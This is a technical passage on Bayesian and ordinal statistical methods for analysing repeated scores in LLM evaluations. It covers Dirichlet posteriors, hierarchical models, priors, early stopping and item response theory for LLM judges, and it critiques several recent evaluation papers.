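For nominal categories, such as the reason given for a refusal, a multinomial model gives every category its own probability. An analyst may also prefer it for ordered scores, for example when a judge gives a 3 to answers that it can't classify. In a regression, each category has its own linear predictor η_k, and

P(category k) = e^(η_k) / Σ e^(η_j)

with one predictor fixed at 0. Comparing two groups on five categories takes four effects, compared with one in the basic cumulative model.

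Bayesian analysis of a multinomial model for repeated answers to one prompt requires only addition when the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. The prior's parameters, α₁ to α₅, act like counts of answers collected in advance. If category k then occurs n_k times, the posterior (the updated distribution after seeing the data) is also Dirichlet, with parameters α_k + n_k.

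Suppose ten samples for one prompt receive these harm scores, and the analyst sets every α to 1, which treats all possible sets of shares as equally likely:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Observed share | .60 | .20 | .10 | 0 | .10 |
| Posterior parameter | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Posterior mean | .47 | .20 | .13 | .07 | .13 |

Each category's posterior mean is its parameter divided by the total, 15. The probability of a 4 or 5 has a beta distribution, the two-category case of the Dirichlet. Its parameters are the sum for categories 4 and 5, which is 3, and the sum for the lower categories, which is 12. The mean is .20 and the 95% credible interval runs from .05 to .43.

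This prior treats the five categories equally, so before any data it gives a 4 or 5 an expected probability of .40. This raises the posterior mean to .20 when only one of ten answers was a 4 or 5. Setting every α to 0.2 gives the prior the weight of one answer instead of five and lowers the estimate to .13. For rare harms, an evaluator should report how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

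The added counts also keep log-odds finite, for analyses that require them, when no sample falls on one side of a cut. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) estimates an LLM judge's category probabilities from its token probabilities or, if the judge reasons before answering, from the share of repeated samples in each category. It then converts these probabilities into a latent position, which it uses to predict human ratings in an ordinal logistic model.

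### Chosen weights and the Dirichlet posterior

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, combine this posterior with weights that the evaluator chooses for the categories. If p_k is the posterior mean for category k, w_k its weight and T the total of the posterior parameters, then for one prompt

mean = Σ w_k p_k

variance = (Σ w_k² p_k − mean²) / (T + 1)

With the harm penalties of 0, 0, 1, 5 and 20 used earlier, the ten samples have an average penalty of 2.1. The posterior mean is 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.7. For a benchmark of M items, the evaluator averages the posterior means and divides the sum of the variances by M². The resulting variance measures uncertainty for those items only.

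Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior and equal numbers of runs, the posterior mean ranks models in the same order as the plain weighted average. The prior pulls every model's score towards the same value by the same fraction, so their order doesn't change. The Dirichlet model therefore contributes an uncertainty estimate that still works with few runs and a way to include earlier data.

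Their main experiments scored answers as right or wrong. They ran 20 models 80 times on each question in four mathematics competitions and used the ranking by average score over all 80 runs as the reference. They compared the Bayesian score with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The Bayesian score's rank correlation with the reference passed .90 within 10 runs in every competition. With 11 models, the Bayesian ranking took an average of 44 runs to converge to the exact reference order for the HMMT competition and 27 for BrUMO, while the best version of Pass@k took about 70 and 49.

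This comparison favours the Bayesian score, because the reference ranking is based on averages. Pass@k estimates a different quantity, which may be the one an evaluator wants when worried about an attacker who can try ten times. The results do show that many runs are needed to rank similar models reliably. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models with true averages of .608 and .621 appeared in the right order only 84% of the time after 80 runs, and it took about 199 runs to reach 95% confidence.

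In simulation, a prior built from runs of an older version of each model improved rankings based on few new runs. But a prior built from 16 old runs eventually made the rankings worse than a uniform prior did, because it kept pulling each model's scores towards those of its old version.

Hariri and colleagues also scored the mathematics answers with 12 sets of categories based on signals such as correctness, formatting, length and confidence. One set distinguishes invalid answers, wrong answers with and without a boxed final result, and correct answers with and without one. The same model ranked first under all the sets they highlight, but some models in the middle changed places. For example, gpt-oss-20b (high) overtook OpenThinker2-32B when the categories included confidence. The credible interval doesn't account for disagreement about how to weight the categories.

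### Sharing information between neighbouring categories

A Dirichlet model ignores the order of the categories. Under a uniform prior, a single score of 5 raises the expected probability of another 5 from .20 to .33 but lowers that of a 4 from .20 to .17. This is strange if 4 and 5 both indicate dangerous answers.

In an ordinal probit model with one position per prompt, by contrast, every score informs the estimates of all five probabilities. With model B's thresholds and a standard normal prior for the position, one score of 5 raises the probability of a 4 on the next sample from .07 to .20. If the thresholds are known and the model is correct, estimating B's probability of a 4 or 5 takes only about 27% as many answers as counting 4s and 5s would need for the same precision. That figure holds for large samples, but the benefit matters most when samples are scarce.

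One position with a fixed spread can't describe two peaks. Suppose a prompt gets a 1 half the time and a 5 half the time. With the same thresholds, the best-fitting position is 0.90, halfway between the lowest and highest thresholds. The model then gives each extreme score a probability of only 8% and puts most of the probability on scores of 2 and 3, which never occur. More samples reduce the uncertainty about this position but don't improve the fit.

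Kher and colleagues compared the two approaches using judges' helpfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, of 100 responses in the HelpSteer2 data set. They wanted to know how many responses each judge would give a 5 more than 75% of the time. They took each judge's score probabilities from its output tokens and simulated repeated ratings from them. They therefore knew the correct counts, which were 10 responses for Qwen3.6-27B and 19 for Gemma-4-31B.

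They also tested adaptive sampling, which chooses the response whose next rating should reduce the uncertainty most. With the Dirichlet model, adaptive sampling reached the same accuracy with 81% to 88% fewer ratings than rating every response equally often. After 2,000 total ratings, its 90% credible intervals contained the right answer in 98% to 100% of runs.

The probit model's 90% intervals contained the right answer in only 13% to 23% of runs with Gemma, which gave some responses mostly very low or very high scores. Adaptive sampling made this worse by directing more ratings to those responses, so the intervals narrowed around a wrong answer sooner.

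For a question about a single cutoff, the Dirichlet model reduces exactly to counting the scores on each side of it. This works for any shape of distribution, so the Dirichlet model is the safer default when each prompt has dozens of samples. When each prompt has only a handful, the ordinal model's extra information may justify its assumptions, provided that the analyst checks for prompts whose scores have two peaks.

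### Checking the fit with simulated data

An analyst can look for such failures by simulating data from the fitted model. The method has four steps:

1. Draw one set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set with the same number of answers from each group and item as the real one.
3. Calculate a summary, such as the number of 4s and 5s.
4. Repeat this many times and see whether the real summary is typical of the simulated ones.

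Whether a model appears to fit can depend on the summary used to check it. With 1,000 answers each from A and B, the model with a single shift predicts about 234 scores of 4 or 5 in the combined data, where the expected number is 250. The simulated totals vary by about 14 by chance, so the model appears to fit. For A alone, however, it predicts about 70 such scores, give or take 8, where the expected number is 200. For this reason, *Ordinal Models* plots real and simulated answers separately for each group.

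A model may also reproduce the overall share of each score while failing on every prompt whose scores have two peaks. The number of prompts that received both a 1 and a 5 is a useful summary for checking this. These checks are somewhat lenient because they use the same data the model was fitted to, so a comparison based on answers left out of the fitting is a useful addition.

### From latent effects back to probabilities

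A latent effect means little to most readers until the analyst converts it into probabilities. In the festival data, the equal-spread probit model estimates that hallucinogen users' mood was 0.39 standard deviations higher than the other group's. The top threshold is 0.69, so the predicted share choosing the best mood is 1 − Φ(0.69) = 24.5% for the other group and 1 − Φ(0.69 − 0.39) = 38.2% for users, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The observed shares were 24.8% and 37.0%.

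The same latent effect can change probabilities by very different amounts. A safety measure that lowers the latent position by 0.5 reduces a 30% chance of a 4 or 5 to 15%, but reduces a 5% chance to 1.6%. An evaluator should therefore report category probabilities for the models and settings of interest, alongside the latent effect. To include uncertainty, the analyst calculates the probabilities for each posterior draw, then takes the mean and interval of the results.

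When items have different positions, the analyst should calculate the probability for each item and then average the results. Suppose half the items are at position 0, half are at position 2, and the cut for a dangerous answer is at 2.5. The probabilities of a dangerous answer are 0.6% and 30.9%, which average to 15.7%. An item at the average position of 1 has a probability of 6.7%, less than half that average.

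## Hierarchical Bayesian ordinal models

A hierarchical model analyses all the language models, items and prompt variants together and treats their deviations as draws from shared populations, whereas a cumulative model that gives each prompt its own position treats every prompt as a separate problem. The hierarchical model estimates each variance component on the latent scale and the category probabilities for any combination of language model, item and prompt.

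### One model for all the scores

Suppose that several language models answer the same items under the same prompt variants, with several samples for each combination. For model m, item i and prompt variant p, the probability that a sample scores k or lower is

P(score ≤ k) = Φ((τ_k − η_mip)/σ_m)

η_mip = α_m + b_i + c_p + u_mi + v_mp + δ_m t

log σ_m = γ_m + λ_m t

The thresholds are τ_k, η is the position of the combination on the latent scale, and σ is the spread of its samples around that position. The variable t is the natural logarithm of the temperature, so it equals 0 at temperature 1. The analyst sets α and γ to 0 for one reference model to fix the zero and the unit of the scale.

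The random effects b, c, u and v are normally distributed with mean zero, and each has its own variance component. The model effect α is treated as a fixed effect because the evaluator wants to compare these particular models.

| Term | What it absorbs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds τ_k | Uneven use of the categories | The analysis has to assume equal steps |
| Model effect α_m | One model's general tendency to score high or low | The analysis can't compare the models |
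| Item effect b_i | Items that get high scores from every model | Comparisons lose the benefit of pairing |
| Prompt effect c_p | Wordings that raise or lower every model's scores | Predictions for a new wording are too confident |
| Model-by-item u_mi | Items that are unusually hard or easy for one model | Repeated samples look like independent evidence about the models |
| Model-by-prompt v_mp | Wordings that suit one model | A difference found under a few wordings looks general |
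| Temperature δ_m, λ_m | Shifts in position and spread between temperatures | The estimates describe a mixture of temperatures |

Leaving out both item terms also shrinks the other effects. If items and samples each vary with a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation is √2. The analysis rescales this total to 1, so a true difference of 0.5 between two models appears as 0.35.

The variance components also determine predictions for a new item under a new wording. At temperature 1,

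P(score ≤ k) = Φ((τ_k − α_m) / √(σ_m² + σ_b² + σ_c² + σ_u² + σ_v²))

Let σ_m² and σ_b² be 1, σ_c² be 0.05, σ_u² be 0.25 and σ_v² be 0.04. If α_m is 0 and the cut for a dangerous answer is at 2.5, the model gives a dangerous answer to 5.1% of new requests. For an item and prompt with no deviations, it gives one 0.6% of the time.

The analyst can add an item-by-prompt interaction if each combination has several samples. If judges supply the scores, the model also needs terms for each judge's severity and for the interaction between judges and language models. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* sets separate thresholds for people and judge models because the two groups may use the categories differently.

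### Repeated samples and the model-by-item term

The model-by-item term is easy to forget and becomes more important as the number of samples grows. Suppose that two models answer the same 50 items, samples have a latent standard deviation of 1, and the model-by-item effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. With K samples per item, the variance of the estimated difference between the models is

2 × 0.25/50 + 2 × 1/(50K)

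More samples reduce only the last part. If the analyst omits the term, the whole variance appears to shrink as K grows. The figures in the table are approximate because they assume the latent values are observed directly.

| Samples per item | Correct standard error | Standard error without the term | True coverage of the resulting 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.095 | 84% |
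| 20 | 0.110 | 0.048 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 32% |

The standard error is still correct with one sample per item, because the estimate of sampling noise includes variation from the interaction. With 100 samples per item, the interval misses the true difference about two thirds of the time.

The model-by-prompt term also adds to the variance, but its contribution shrinks only as the number of prompts increases. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and five prompts, it adds 2 × 0.04/5 = 0.016, more than the 0.010 from the model-by-item term. With 20 samples per item, this raises the standard error from 0.110 to 0.167.

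### Temperature changes position and spread

The earlier example of a model that scores 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities .6, .3 and .1 at temperature 1 shows why temperature needs two terms. Keeping the thresholds from temperature 1, these values reproduce its probabilities exactly:

| Temperature | Position | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

If the analyst changed only the position and matched the share of 1s at temperature 0.5, the model would predict a 3 in 3.5% of answers, compared with the true figure of 2.2%.

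The direction of the shift depends on the item. If the probabilities were .1, .3 and .6 instead, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would move the position up by 0.40. A single slope δ_m for all items would average these opposite shifts and could wrongly suggest that temperature has no effect. An analysis with several temperatures should therefore let the slope vary between items. Temperature 0 needs separate treatment because its logarithm is not finite.

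### Partial pooling

Hierarchical models pull the estimate for each item towards the overall average. The calculation is simplest for scores on their original scale, assuming that item means and sampling noise are normal and that the analyst knows both variances. The weight on an item's own mean is then

w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)

and the overall mean gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. With the between-item variance of 0.8 and within-item variance of 0.6 from the running example, w is 0.8/1.1 = 0.73 for 2 samples and 0.8/0.83 = 0.96 for 20.

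Suppose the benchmark average is 1.5 and one item scores 5 on both of its samples. Partial pooling estimates the item's mean as 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 1.5 ≈ 4.05. If the item had 20 samples and all scored 5, the estimate would be 4.87. With 2 samples per item, partial pooling reduces the average squared error over many items from 0.30 to 0.22, because some item means are extreme by luck.

Pooling makes the estimate worse for an item that is truly dangerous. The model assumes that item effects come from a single normal distribution, which is a poor description of a benchmark where 1% of requests always get a 5 and the rest always get a 1. An evaluator searching for the worst item should collect more responses to the suspicious items instead of relying on their pooled estimates.

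Pooling barely matters for the overall mean when every item has the same number of samples, because the adjustments cancel. It matters more when the numbers differ. If the evaluator averages all the scores, an item with 20 samples has ten times the weight of an item with 2, but in the hierarchical estimate it has only 1.3 times the weight.

An ordinal model has no single pooling weight, because the information in a score depends on where the item lies relative to the thresholds. Pooling also uses the population of items to give a finite estimate for an item that has received only 1s. Without pooling, such an item has no finite best estimate, because the fit keeps improving as its position moves down.

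Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the scores, the analyst has no reason to expect an item to resemble some items more than others. If items are grouped by topic or template, the model needs another random effect for the group. When the groups are unknown, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) finds them by clustering embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text. On benchmarks of adversarial attacks, this method reduced the mean absolute error by 4% to 73%.

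### Priors when there are few prompts

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for every parameter, and a very wide prior on a latent scale can favor extreme answers. Suppose the outer thresholds are at −2 and 2, and the analyst gives a model's position a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This prior implies an 84% chance that either the lowest or the highest category receives more than half of the model's answers. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 5%. Analysts can check a prior by simulating scores from it and seeing whether they look plausible.

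The prior most influences estimates of variance components with few levels. A common choice for a standard deviation is the half-normal, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. The next table shows what two such priors imply for the standard deviation between prompts, assuming the analyst knows each prompt's average effect exactly and these effects have a sample variance of 0.05.

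| Prior scale | 3 prompts: median and 95% interval | 10 prompts: median and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.52) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.38) |
| 1 | 0.36 (0.13 to 1.36) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.45) |

With three prompts, the upper limit is more than twice as high under the wider prior, so the choice of prior would determine how uncertain the evaluator appears about a new wording. With ten prompts, the choice makes little difference. An evaluator with only a few prompts should report results under at least two reasonable priors.

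### HiBayES and conventional methods

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues for using hierarchical Bayesian models in AI evaluation and provides a software package. Its three examples use tasks with right or wrong answers, so they test the hierarchical structure but not the ordinal thresholds.

The first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in coding, from 1,257 items, and in reasoning, from 6,768 items. The estimates were .47 for coding (95% interval .44 to .49) and .84 for reasoning (.83 to .85). Luettgau and colleagues report that conventional standard errors are much narrower than these intervals and could encourage overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives margins of about .028 and .009, almost the same as the Bayesian model's.

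They also criticise the pooled average, which is about .78 because reasoning has more items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the domains. The choice between the two is a choice of estimand, and an evaluator who wants equal weights can average the two domain means, which gives .655 with a standard error of about .007 for these two domains.

Neither approach supports strong conclusions about domains in general, because two domains provide little information about how much domains vary. On the log-odds scale, the model's half-normal prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale parameter of 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. The two observed domains differ by 1.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3. Any conclusion about a new domain would depend heavily on that prior.

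The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Both ordinary t tests and the hierarchical model showed that GPT-4o was better on DS-1000 and BoolQ. For DS-1000, the 95% intervals were .34 to .40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and .47 to .53 for GPT-4o. Neither analysis used the fact that both models had answered the same items.

Luettgau and colleagues treat intervals that do not overlap as evidence that two models differ, and an interval that lies entirely within another as evidence that the models are equivalent. Hariri and colleagues also recommend declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than necessary. If two independent estimates are .50 and .56, each with a posterior standard deviation of .02, their 95% intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from .005 to .115, which excludes zero.

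The rule for equivalence is less safe because a model with few samples has a wide interval, which can easily contain another model's interval even if their true performance differs considerably. It is safer to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference and check whether it lies within a range of differences too small to matter.

The third example is the closest to repeated ordinal scoring. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on the 165 tasks of the agent benchmark GAIA, with about ten repeats per setting and 11,650 attempts in total. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each combination of language model, task and reasoning setting its own success rate, predicted the data better than a binomial model in which every language model shared the same task effects. This is good evidence that statistical models of repeated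 data should include something like the model-by-item term.

They also conclude that reasoning effort affects performance, because the beta-binomial model with reasoning effects beat a binomial model without them. The two models also differ in their response distribution, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. A beta-binomial model without reasoning effects would be a cleaner reference. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

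A later study with the same package, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the reasoning effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. Stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but a prior that pulls estimates towards a common value makes them stable even if that value is wrong.

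### Separating judges from the models they score

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applies ordered-logistic models to LLM judges. The paper uses only simulated data, so its examples demonstrate the method but don't measure how biased real judges are.

A basic model for scores from 1 to 10 has a latent position that depends on which judge gave the score and which language model wrote the answer. Estimating both effects together lets an evaluator compare two language models and learn how harsh the judge is from the same scores. Adding an interaction between judge and language model lets the evaluator check whether a judge favours particular models. In one simulation, each of two judges came from the same family as one of the language models. The estimates suggested that judges preferred their own family,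 but the credible intervals partly overlapped.

Another simulation has three human graders and three judge models. In the hierarchical model, each grader's severity comes from a normal distribution for its type, so the analyst can pool information within each type and compare the two types overall. This model predicted the scores about as well as a simpler model without groups. Dubois and colleagues say that analysts should usually choose the simpler model in such cases.

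Their most useful example concerns agreement between graders. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose one grader scores four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, and another scores them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The two graders order the answers identically, but the version of α for interval scores is −0.43. Adding 3 to each of the second grader's scores raises α to 1.

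Dubois and colleagues do the equivalent with the fitted ordinal model:

1. Draw a set of parameters from the posterior.
2. Subtract each grader's severity from the latent positions of the scores it gave.
3. Simulate new scores from the adjusted positions and calculate α.
4. Repeat for many draws to get a distribution of α.

In their simulated data, α was below zero before adjustment and substantially higher after it, so most of the disagreement came from constant differences in severity. Like the generalizability coefficient, the adjusted α measures agreement about ranking.

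This last simulation has only four items, and each of two language models answers each item 25 times. The analysis includes effects for items and for grader-by-item combinations, but not for model-by-item combinations or individual answers, although several graders score each answer. With real data, both omissions would probably make the interval for the difference between the language models too narrow.

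The priors also need adjusting before reuse. They put the lowest threshold near −4, which makes a score of 1 rare, and give the average position a standard deviation of 1. If 70% of harm scores were 1, the average position would have to be about −4.85, almost five prior standard deviations from zero.

Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a difference as negligible if its credible interval lies entirely between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.18 would raise a probability from 50% to 54.5%. For rare severe harm, an evaluator might want to define the negligible range in terms of the probability of a score of 4 or 5.

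### Stopping an evaluation early

Pilditch's optstop package (August 2026) uses hierarchical models to determine when to stop sampling. It refits the model as scores arrive and stops when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5% of the scale. It can stop sampling a single item or a whole combination of language model and task.

For ordinal scores, the package fits a cumulative logit model with a random position for each item. The average position has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2, and the standard deviation between items has an exponential prior with a mean of 1. The stopping rule tracks the most common category, the estimand described earlier. If the scores are too spread out to have a clear peak, the package can instead stop once it has measured the spread precisely. Pilditch also provides a Dirichlet model for cases such as scores with two peaks.

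The validation crosses three types of score with three levels of performance. Each of the nine cells has about 200 items and 10 samples per item. Pilditch ran every cell to the end and recorded where the rule would have stopped.

| Type of score | Trials saved in the three cells | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59% to 84% | 73% |
| Ordinal, 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 75% |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 95% |

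The average score at the stopping point differed from the full-run average by a mean of 0.006 and a maximum of 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. In paired tests on each cell, six of the nine cells met the criterion for equivalence and three were inconclusive. All nine met it after a meta-analysis pulled their estimates towards a common value. That result depends on the assumption that stopping early has similar effects in every cell.

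The choice of the most common category is a problem for evaluators who want a mean. Pilditch replayed each ordinal cell 15 times with the items in different orders. The credible interval at the stopping point contained the full-run mean in 0, 12 and 1 of the 15 replays for the low, middle and high cells. Pilditch explains that the interval describes a different quantity, so the misses are not a failure of coverage. An evaluator can still calculate the mean from the stopped data, but the stopping rule does not ensure that it is precise.

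Item order also affected how long the ordinal runs lasted. The rule saved 96% to 97% of trials in the replays, compared with 57% to 92% in the original order.

When harm is rare, the most common category is a poor basis for deciding when to stop sampling. If 2% of answers score 5 and nearly all the rest score 1, the first 60 answers will contain no 5s about 30% of the time, yet the most common category will already be clear. As a safeguard, the package requires an interval five times narrower when estimated performance is below 1% of the maximum. But on a scale from 1 to 5, it would record a most common score of 1 as 20% of the maximum, so the safeguard would not apply.

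Agreement with the full run shows that the extra samples would have changed little. It doesn't show that either estimate is correct, because both use the same prompts, items and judge. Simulated data are a harder test because the true answers are known. When Pilditch simulated right-or-wrong scores that varied moderately between items, the hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time.

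### Fitting and comparing the models

Software usually fits these models with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a long sequence, or chain, of parameter values whose distribution approaches the posterior. The analyst runs several chains from different starting points and checks three diagnostics before interpreting the results. R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision. Divergences mark places where the sampler could not follow the posterior accurately, and there should be few or none.

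Ordinal models can fail these checks badly. In one of Pilditch's supplementary analyses, 7,982 of 8,000 draws were divergent, R̂ reached 1.14 and the effective sample size fell to 23. Pilditch calls the estimates unreliable but notes that they rank the three conditions in the same order as a continuous model that converged. The ordinal model's ranking would deserve little confidence without this agreement.

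When the random-effect variance is small or the data are sparse, the model is often easier to sample from if the analyst draws z_i from a standard normal distribution and sets each random effect to b_i = σ_b z_i. This is mathematically equivalent to drawing b_i directly from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_b.

A model that converges may still fit the data poorly. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) analyses people's ratings of messages written by a language model, with a random intercept and slope for each participant. It reports only the ordinal results because the linear models converged poorly, while the ordinal ones converged well. Ordinal regression is a sensible choice for such ratings, but the convergence problem is weak evidence for it. Linear models usually converge when fitted to bounded ratings, so the priors or the parameterisation may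 have caused the problem.

Analysts often compare converged models by estimating how well each would predict data left out of the fitting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared models this way in a study of whether access to language models helped novices with five laboratory tasks, compared with internet access alone. The researchers selected a model that partially pooled the tasks and had a random effect for each participant's skill. They also fitted a separate cumulative logit model to the furthest step participants reached in each task. A sequential model would be a natural alternative for this outcome, because participants complete the steps in order.

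An evaluator who wants to generalize to new items needs to compare statistical models by leaving out whole items, because leaving out single samples only tests predictions for items already in the data used to fit the model. Keeping the model-by-item term is safer when samples are repeated, even if it barely improves predictions, because the standard error of the comparison between language models depends on it.

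With five language models, 50 items and 10 prompt variants, the full model has 360 random effects, and 20 samples per combination produce 50,000 scores. If the temperature is the same throughout, all samples from one combination have the same category probabilities. The analyst can therefore replace the individual scores with the number in each category for each of the 2,500 combinations, which gives the same posterior much faster.

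Some evaluators may reasonably decide that an overall mean doesn't justify this effort. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chooses frequentist methods for its software package, but acknowledges that one of its own recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. NIST points out that evaluators can check the additional assumptions of mixed models, and that these checks can expose problems in a benchmark's design.

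## Item response theory for repeated ratings

A hierarchical model with a severity effect for each judge assumes that judges differ only in how high or low they score. Judges may also differ in how well their scores separate good texts from bad ones. Item response theory (IRT) models estimate this property, called discrimination, along with the quality of each text.

### The graded response model

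Samejima's graded response model, published in 1969, gives each text a latent quality θ and each judge a discrimination a and a set of thresholds β. On a five-point scale, for k from 2 to 5,

P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − β_k)))

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* shows that the formula follows from the same latent-value argument as the cumulative model, with position θ and logistic noise of scale 1/a.

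Suppose two judges both have thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Judge S (sharp) has a discrimination of 2, and judge B (blunt) has one of 0.5.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge S, quality 0 | .05 | .22 | .46 | .22 | .05 | 3.00 |
| Judge B, quality 0 | .32 | .12 | .12 | .12 | .32 | 3.00 |
| Judge S, quality 1 | .01 | .04 | .22 | .46 | .27 | 3.95 |
| Judge B, quality 1 | .22 | .10 | .12 | .12 | .44 | 3.46 |

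For a text of quality 0, both judges have a mean score of 3, so neither is harsher. But judge B's noise is so wide that most of its scores are in the lowest or highest category. When quality rises to 1, judge S's mean rises by 0.95 and judge B's by only 0.46. At quality 0, about 15 independent scores from judge B provide as much information about the text as one score from judge S.

In the notation of the cumulative logit model, the position is aθ and the thresholds are aβ_k. If all judges have the same discrimination and the qualities come from a normal distribution, the graded response model is an ordinal regression with a random effect for each text and separate thresholds for each judge. If discrimination varies between judges, the text's random effect is multiplied by a different number for each judge, which is equivalent to giving each judge its own latent spread, 1/a. Standard mixed-model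 software usually can't fit this version because it multiplies two unknown quantities, but IRT packages and general Bayesian software can.

A judge can have low discrimination because its scores vary at random from run to run, or because it consistently rewards something other than the quality that the other judges measure. In the second case, the judge can give identical scores in every run and still have a discrimination near zero, so scoring each text more than once can distinguish the two causes.

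### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model gives every judge the same discrimination and describes differences between judges by severity alone. Linacre introduced it in 1989 for tests marked by several examiners. If rater j answers question i about text n,

log[P(score k)/P(score k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − s_j − τ_k

where θ_n is the latent quality of the text, δ_i the difficulty of getting a high score on the question, s_j the rater's severity and τ_k a threshold. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, a rater with severity 0 gives a text of quality 0 a mean score of 3. A rater with severity 1 gives it a mean of 2.13.

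The formula is an adjacent-category logit regression with an effect for each text, question and rater. If some of these effects are random, it is a generalised linear mixed model, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* notes.

The Rasch model assumes that all raters have the same discrimination, so a text's total score contains all the information the ratings provide about its quality. If every rater scores every text on every question, the model ranks the texts the same way a plain average does. It changes the ranking only when raters score different sets of texts, because it can then correct for some texts having had harsher raters. The graded response model can change the ranking even with complete data, because it gives more weight to raters with higher discrimination.

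Analysts in the two traditions also respond differently to poor fit. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that a Rasch analyst treats misfit as evidence of a problem with the questions, the raters or the concept being measured, and doesn't add parameters to remove it. This approach is useful when designing a new rating scale, but an evaluator who has to use existing judges that differ in how well they discriminate has more reason to let the discrimination parameter vary.

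### Who responds and what measures

Item response theory (IRT) was developed to model people's answers to test questions. In an evaluation of language models, the analyst can treat several things as the respondent, whose trait is measured, or as the item used to measure it, and this choice determines what the discrimination parameter means.

| Question | Respondent | Item | Discrimination describes |
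|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model performs best? | Language model | Question | How sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones |
| Does a judge's scoring survive rewording? | Scored text | Version of the judge's prompt | How sharply the judge separates texts under that wording |
| How should several judges' scores be combined? | Scored text | Judge | How sharply a judge separates good texts from bad ones |
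| Which judge marks most accurately? | Judge | Scored text | How sharply a text separates good judges from bad ones |

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* uses the first arrangement and adds the judge as a rater with its own severity. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses the second. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the third. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the fourth, with 17 language models grading students' answers that experts have already labelled.

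An evaluator who compares language models on free-text answers needs two of these arrangements at once. The judges measure the quality of each text, and the quality of a text depends in turn on the model that wrote it:

θ_text = ability of the model − difficulty of the question + model-by-question effect + deviation of this sample

Without the second step, the analysis may show that a judge can tell good texts from bad ones, but it can't show how precisely we can compare two models using the scores.

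### Local independence

Both models assume local independence, which means that, given the latent trait and the item's parameters, one response gives no further information about another. Two judges may both give a text a 5 because it is good, which is consistent with the assumption. But if both also like its formatting, which has nothing to do with quality, their scores remain related after accounting for quality, and the assumption fails.

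Repeated scores from one judge nearly always violate this assumption. Suppose text quality has a variance of 1, a judge's lasting like or dislike of particular texts has a variance of 0.25, and the noise in a single run has a variance of 0.5. An analyst who treats every run as a separate item attributes the judge's lasting preferences to quality, because they recur in every run. The table compares the share of variance in the average score that the analyst would attribute to quality with the true share.

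| Runs per text | Apparent share | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | .91 | .73 |
| 20 | .98 | .78 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .80 |

Near-identical prompts cause the same problem, since correcting a typo in an instruction is unlikely to change which texts a judge rates highly. Each extra version adds little new evidence, but the model treats it as an independent measurement.

The remedy is to model what the responses share. In educational tests, several questions about one passage form a testlet, and the analyst adds an effect for each combination of person and passage. Cong and colleagues did this for graders, because many of the students' answers responded to the same question. The probability that grader i labels answer j correctly has log-odds of

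θ_i − b_j + u_it

where b_j is the difficulty of grading the answer and u_it is the grader's deviation on question t. For repeated scores, the equivalent is a random effect for each combination of judge and text. For repeated answers from a language model, it is the model-by-item term of the hierarchical model.

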